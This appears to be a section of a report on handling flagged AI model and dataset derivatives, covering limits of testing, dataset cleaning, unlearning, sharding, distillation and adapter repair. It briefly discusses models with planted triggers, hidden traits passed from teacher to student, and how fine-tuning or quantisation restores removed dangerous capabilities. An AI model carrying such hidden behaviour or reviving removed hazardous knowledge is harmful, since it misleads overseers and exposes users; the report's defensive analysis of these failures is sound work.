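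Pinterest's order of work would also save money, because every derivative would get a cheap screen and only the few candidates left would get more expensive tests. But the screen must rarely miss the hazard, since no later step will catch a hazardous derivative that it clears.

### What a clean result leaves open

Some flags concern facts that a test can confirm or rule out, at least for a dataset, but others concern behaviour that a tester may not know how to trigger.

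| Reason for the flag | What a test can establish | What remains possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | Whether a dataset contains known images; whether an adapter resembles known abuse adapters | Uncatalogued images; a complete model that combines what it learned from lawful ones |
| Personal data or copied text | That a model repeats particular passages | Other passages, or the same ones after fine-tuning |
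| Unlawful acquisition | Nothing conclusive; the evidence is in the developer's records | The whole complaint |
| Bad data | Whether labels are wrong or records duplicated | Plausible records that somebody invented |
| Planted behaviour | That a known trigger works | Any trigger or behaviour the tester didn't think of |
| Dangerous capability | That a model can do a particular task | Skills that better prompts or further training would bring out |

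Planted behaviour is the hardest case. The fingerprint method worked despite a hidden trigger because the researchers had decided in advance to look for age. Someone testing a language model for sabotage, or for hidden traits that a student model picked up from its teacher, has no such short list of things to look for. In both cases, a derivative's lineage is still a better reason for suspicion than its test results, and a host that can't accept the risk has to withdraw derivatives even if they pass every available test.

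Clean results also go out of date. The maker may upload new weights, a charity may add images to its catalogue, or a researcher may find a better way to extract memorised text. A host should therefore record the version, method and date of each test, and test again after any such change.

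## Repairing a derivative instead of withdrawing it

A maker can sometimes remove a hazard from a derivative and keep the rest. For a dataset, this may mean deleting a few rows, and anyone with the file can confirm they are gone. Repairing a model takes more work, and the repair is much harder to check.

### Cleaning a dataset by comparing versions

People can use Re-LAION-5B, LAION's cleaned list of image links, to repair what they built from the original list. Someone with a subset of the original finds every link that is in the old list but not in the new one, then deletes those links and any pictures downloaded from them. Someone who has mixed LAION's links with other sources can do the same, because the comparison doesn't affect entries from elsewhere. The same repair also removes links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children.

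The holder would lose little data. If the subset of 625,000 highly rated images were a random selection, it would lose about 7,000 entries under the milder of LAION's two cleaned versions and 19,000 under the stricter one. Nearly all of the removed entries would be lawful.

Comparing a derived dataset with its parent finds only the entries that still match. If the maker discarded the links and saved the pictures under new names, there are no links to compare. The maker could compare exact fingerprints of the files instead, but these will not match if the pictures have been shrunk or saved in another format. New captions do not affect a comparison of links alone, but they prevent whole rows from matching. When the comparison misses a flagged picture, the picture stays in the dataset, and the maker may believe it has gone. Keeping each item's original link or identifier would prevent most of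 these misses.

Deleting flagged rows doesn't always produce the dataset that the maker would have built without them. Many pipelines keep the first of several similar items and drop the rest. If the kept item is later deleted, rerunning the pipeline without it would keep one of the dropped items instead. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) works out which dropped records a publisher must store to reproduce that result exactly, and finds that the answer depends on how many future deletions the publisher promises to handle. An exact result isn't always desirable, because a maker should not let a near-copy of a deleted abuse image back in. A near-copy of a withdrawn computer program, however, may be someone else's lawful work.

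### Getting users to install the repair

The Stack, a collection of source code for training language models, relies on its terms of use to extend removals to downloaded copies. Programmers can ask BigCode, the research project that publishes it, to remove their code. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, anyone who downloads the dataset agrees to move to the latest usable version, and anyone who hosts a copy must impose the same terms. BigCode collects users' email addresses to tell them about changes. It plans to update the dataset every three months, according to its *Datasets* page, so even a user who follows the terms could hold withdrawn code for that long. People had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023, according to The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, so checking every copy would be impractical.

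The terms cover copies of the dataset but don't mention models trained on it. In *Queries for the latest usable version*, a user named kiyono asked whether developers would have to retrain their models each time a new version came out. In *Legal issue(s)*, another user, arborelia, complained that the language model StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1, which contained arborelia's code, and not on version 2.1, which left it out. Read literally, the duty to update wouldn't require anyone to retrain StarCoder2.

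The 2026 release seems to rely less on a duty to update. The page for the full collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, gives an open licence and doesn't mention such a duty. Hugging Face removes opted-out code before each patch release, but this helps only if people download the dataset again. Version 2 contained file identifiers, which users had to look up elsewhere to get the code. Version 3 includes the code itself, so an old copy still contains any code removed since.

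Maintainers can also do the checking themselves. *SURGE* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for forecasting online discussion, based on 817,442 posts about 67 public events. Before each release, the maintainers look up every post again. If its author has deleted it or made it private, they drop it from the released text selections, along with any reply links that point to it. They record the removals in a changelog. Users don't have to check anything, but deletions reach them only with the next version.

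This procedure leaves two gaps. Su and colleagues tell researchers who want to repeat a published result to use the version of the dataset it was based on, which may contain posts that people have since deleted. The deletion rules also don't mention recalculating the counts and average sentiment scores that the dataset derives from the posts. One deleted post will barely change an average over hundreds, so leaving these figures unchanged may be acceptable for a privacy complaint.

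Twitter set a tighter schedule for updating the data in a 2021 contest. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (Belli, Tejani and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of about a billion records that shrank as users deleted their posts. Participants had to keep their copies up to date, and received a file listing only what they had to erase. Such a list is convenient, but anyone with an old copy can also use it to identify the posts people wanted to withdraw. LAION avoided that problem by removing many harmless links along with the suspect ones.

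### Retraining all or part of a model

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes two standards for deleting data from a model. Exact deletion produces the same model as retraining without the data, while certified deletion produces one that is statistically close to it. Retraining from scratch meets the exact standard by definition, if the developer still has the training data and knows which items to leave out, but it takes about as much computation as the original training.

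Sharding, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the computation needed for exact deletion if the developer sets it up before training. Suppose a developer splits a million images at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate classifier on each. The 20 classifiers vote on every answer. To delete one image, the developer retrains only the classifier trained on it, which takes about 5 per cent of the original computation.

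The saving shrinks quickly as the number of deletions grows. With S shards and k images to delete, the average number of classifiers to retrain is:

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ]

With 20 shards, ten deletions require retraining eight classifiers on average, or 40 per cent of the work of retraining them all. A hundred deletions require retraining nearly all of them. A developer who expects flags on whole datasets could give each parent dataset its own shard. Withdrawing a parent would then mean dropping one classifier, with no retraining. The disadvantage is lower accuracy, since each classifier learns from far less data. Voting also suits classifiers better than chatbots.

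Another exact method replays a recorded training run without the deleted items. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) tested the replay procedure on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and reproduced every weight exactly, both for an unchanged run and for one with a random 5 per cent of the data deleted. The method requires the developer to have recorded the original run for this purpose, so it can't repair the models already on Hugging Face.

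Some simpler models allow deletion by subtraction. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, the training data enter the model only through two sums, so the developer can subtract an item's contribution from them. If such a model is built on top of an existing network, however, exact deletion is guaranteed only for the data added later. The maker of a derivative could delete their own data and still pass on everything the existing network had learned.

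### Whether unlearning lasts

Most unlearning methods for language models are only approximate. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. In the method of McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, each step is roughly:

new weights = old weights + step size × G⁻¹ × g

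Here g is the direction that most quickly makes the forget set less likely, and G measures how much each change in the weights would alter the model's answers on retained text. Dividing by G makes the update favour changes that have little effect on those answers.

In one test, researchers trained a Llama 2 model on facts about invented authors, then tried to make it forget 5 per cent of those authors. Its answers about them became statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model retrained without them. But its answers about the remaining authors were noticeably worse, scoring 0.61 for similarity to the correct text, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

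#### After fine-tuning

McKinney and colleagues also used unlearning to lower a model's score on questions about biology relevant to weapons. They then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps of eight examples each, and nearly all of the lost performance returned. For two older unlearning methods, even training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. The new method held up better against Wikipedia text, but not against harmless virology papers.

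This is a serious weakness in a parent model because fine-tuning is one of the most common ways to make a derivative. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that no attacker is needed, since harmless training data that doesn't overlap with the forgotten content can bring it back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites similar results for image classifiers and for diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. In the classifier study, models retrained without the data resisted this effect. A good test therefore gives an unlearned model and a retrained one the same further training and then compares them.

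Some newer unlearning methods are designed to withstand later fine-tuning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method preserved more of the unlearning than an established method did. A host still can't test every kind of fine-tuning that strangers might try.

#### After quantisation

Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning, even with no further training. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. If four-bit rounding allows only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.3 and the repair is lost. Eight-bit rounding has steps about a sixteenth as large, so the two values stay different. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning tends to make many tiny changes because larger ones would damage the rest of the model.

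*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) found that existing methods lost almost all of their effect when models were rounded to four bits. Its own method pushes the model's output scores for forgotten examples far enough from the originals that the difference survives rounding. *KUDA* (2026) also resisted recovery at four and eight bits, although its models became somewhat less useful at four.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives figures for a third method. On one measure of how much a model had memorised of the news text it was meant to forget, the unlearned model scored 1.10 before four-bit rounding and 5.79 after it. A rounded model that had never gone through unlearning scored 46.40, so most of the repair survived rounding. But a rounded model retrained without the text scored 20.06. Since the unlearned model scored lower than one that had never seen the text,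 it seems more likely to be suppressing the text than to have lost it.

Developers can therefore largely solve the quantisation problem if they test for it, but the older methods remain unsafe for any model that people are likely to compress.

#### Distilling the unlearned model

Distilling an unlearned model into a new one seems to make the removal more durable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model can behave as if a capability has been removed and still relearn it quickly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then taught the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model that had been taught to copy the same outputs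 learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

A developer repairing a real model has no such clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first, then distilled the unlearned model into a new network that started with random weights. The new network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did, and in some tests nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

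Because starting from random weights is expensive, they also tried scrambling the unlearned model only partly before distilling into it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Raising α makes relearning harder but requires more training to restore the model's useful skills. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. The models in that test were tiny by current standards. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, the method slowed the return of dangerous knowledge but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained it too little, since they used text equal to 0.015 per cent of the original training data.

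The experiments cover skills and knowledge but not planted behaviour. Hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared base, so a student that starts from random weights should be less likely to pick them up than one whose weights are only partly scrambled.

### Why repairing the parent is not enough

Let P be a parent model's original weights, u the change made by unlearning, and c the change that someone else made by fine-tuning the original. The repaired parent is P + u. The fine-tuned model is a separate file, so it is still P + c.

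The derivative's maker could add the repair, giving P + c + u. When McKinney and colleagues tried this, the old update lowered the dangerous-biology score again, even for models fine-tuned directly on the forget set. It restored only part of the original effect, but it took much less compute than unlearning from scratch.

The same sum describes an old adapter loaded onto a repaired parent, because the adapter supplies c, so its users may get some of the repair by switching parents. But McKinney and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, so using an old adapter with a repaired parent still needs to be tested. Their method also requires someone to control the weights. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can add the update every time, but a person who downloads a model can leave it out.

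The maker could instead repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired parent. This gives the derivative a better starting point, but the fine-tuning may bring the hazard back. Only a parent rebuilt without the data avoids that risk, but it creates a different problem for adapters.

#### Adapters that no longer fit

An old adapter won't fit a parent model that the developer has retrained from random weights, and the parent's design may also have changed. *Heirloom* (2026) considers personal adapters on phones, each about 35 megabytes for a base model with 1.7 billion weights. In the upgrade it describes, the new base model has fewer layers, most of them of a different type, so many of the places where the old adapter attached no longer exist. The new model also numbers its tokens differently.

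Retraining the adapter requires its original training data, which *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes is often unavailable. That paper and *LoRA-X* (2025) both propose ways to convert an adapter to work with a new model without that data. In one example, LoRA-X transferred a drawing style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a related model. These methods depend on the old and new models having similar layers, so they suit a modest update better than a complete rebuild. Conversion can also carry over a hazard that the adapter itself learned.

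*ReLoRA* (2026) warns that for a company with many adapters in use, retraining each one is expensive and delays the new version. It proposes starting from the old adapter and using the known difference between the two parent models to speed up retraining.

#### Testing and approval

Even if repairing a derivative takes no new training, its maker has to test it again to check that the hazard is gone, the useful skills remain and any safeguards still work. A bank or hospital may then have to approve the new version before staff can use it.

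These delays add up along a chain. Suppose repairing a parent takes four weeks, and each later maker needs two weeks to adapt their model, three to test it and one to get it approved. The first derivative is ready after ten weeks, the next after 16 and the third after 22. If one maker has abandoned their project, the repair stops there, unless the makers further down can rebuild from an earlier model. A host that quarantines the whole chain until every repair is finished keeps the last derivative offline for five months.

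### Choosing a repair

| Route | Cost | Strength of guarantee | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete listed items from a dataset | Low | Exact for items that still match | Short once the list exists |
| Require the latest version | Low for each user | Depends on users complying | Until the next release and the user's update |
| Retrain the whole model | About the original cost | Exact for the items left out | The full training time |
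| Retrain affected shards | 5 per cent for one deletion in the example; nearly everything for a hundred | Exact | Short for a few deletions |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually far below full retraining | None in most cases; fine-tuning or rounding may reverse it | Short, plus testing |
| Unlearn, then distil | 60 to 80 per cent of retraining in small models | Good test results, but no formal guarantee | Close to retraining |

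How strong the guarantee must be depends on the harm. In the earlier invented example, withdrawing a derivative cost 1 unit and leaving a hazardous one available cost H. Let r be the cost of a repair and s the share of the harm that remains afterwards. For a derivative known to be hazardous, repair is better than withdrawal if:

r + sH < 1

If the burden of the repair is 0.3 units, the repair must remove more than 93 per cent of the harm when H is 10, and more than 99.3 per cent when H is 100. Deleting matched items from a dataset can meet that standard, but unlearning probably can't if 200 steps of fine-tuning can reverse it, at least for a model that anyone can download.

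Unlearning is more useful as a stopgap when people can reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer can apply it within days, check whether the hazard returns, and reapply it after each round of fine-tuning while working on a slower rebuild. If the model is downloadable, the host should keep the old version in quarantine until the rebuild is ready, because any copy downloaded in the meantime may be used to build further derivatives.
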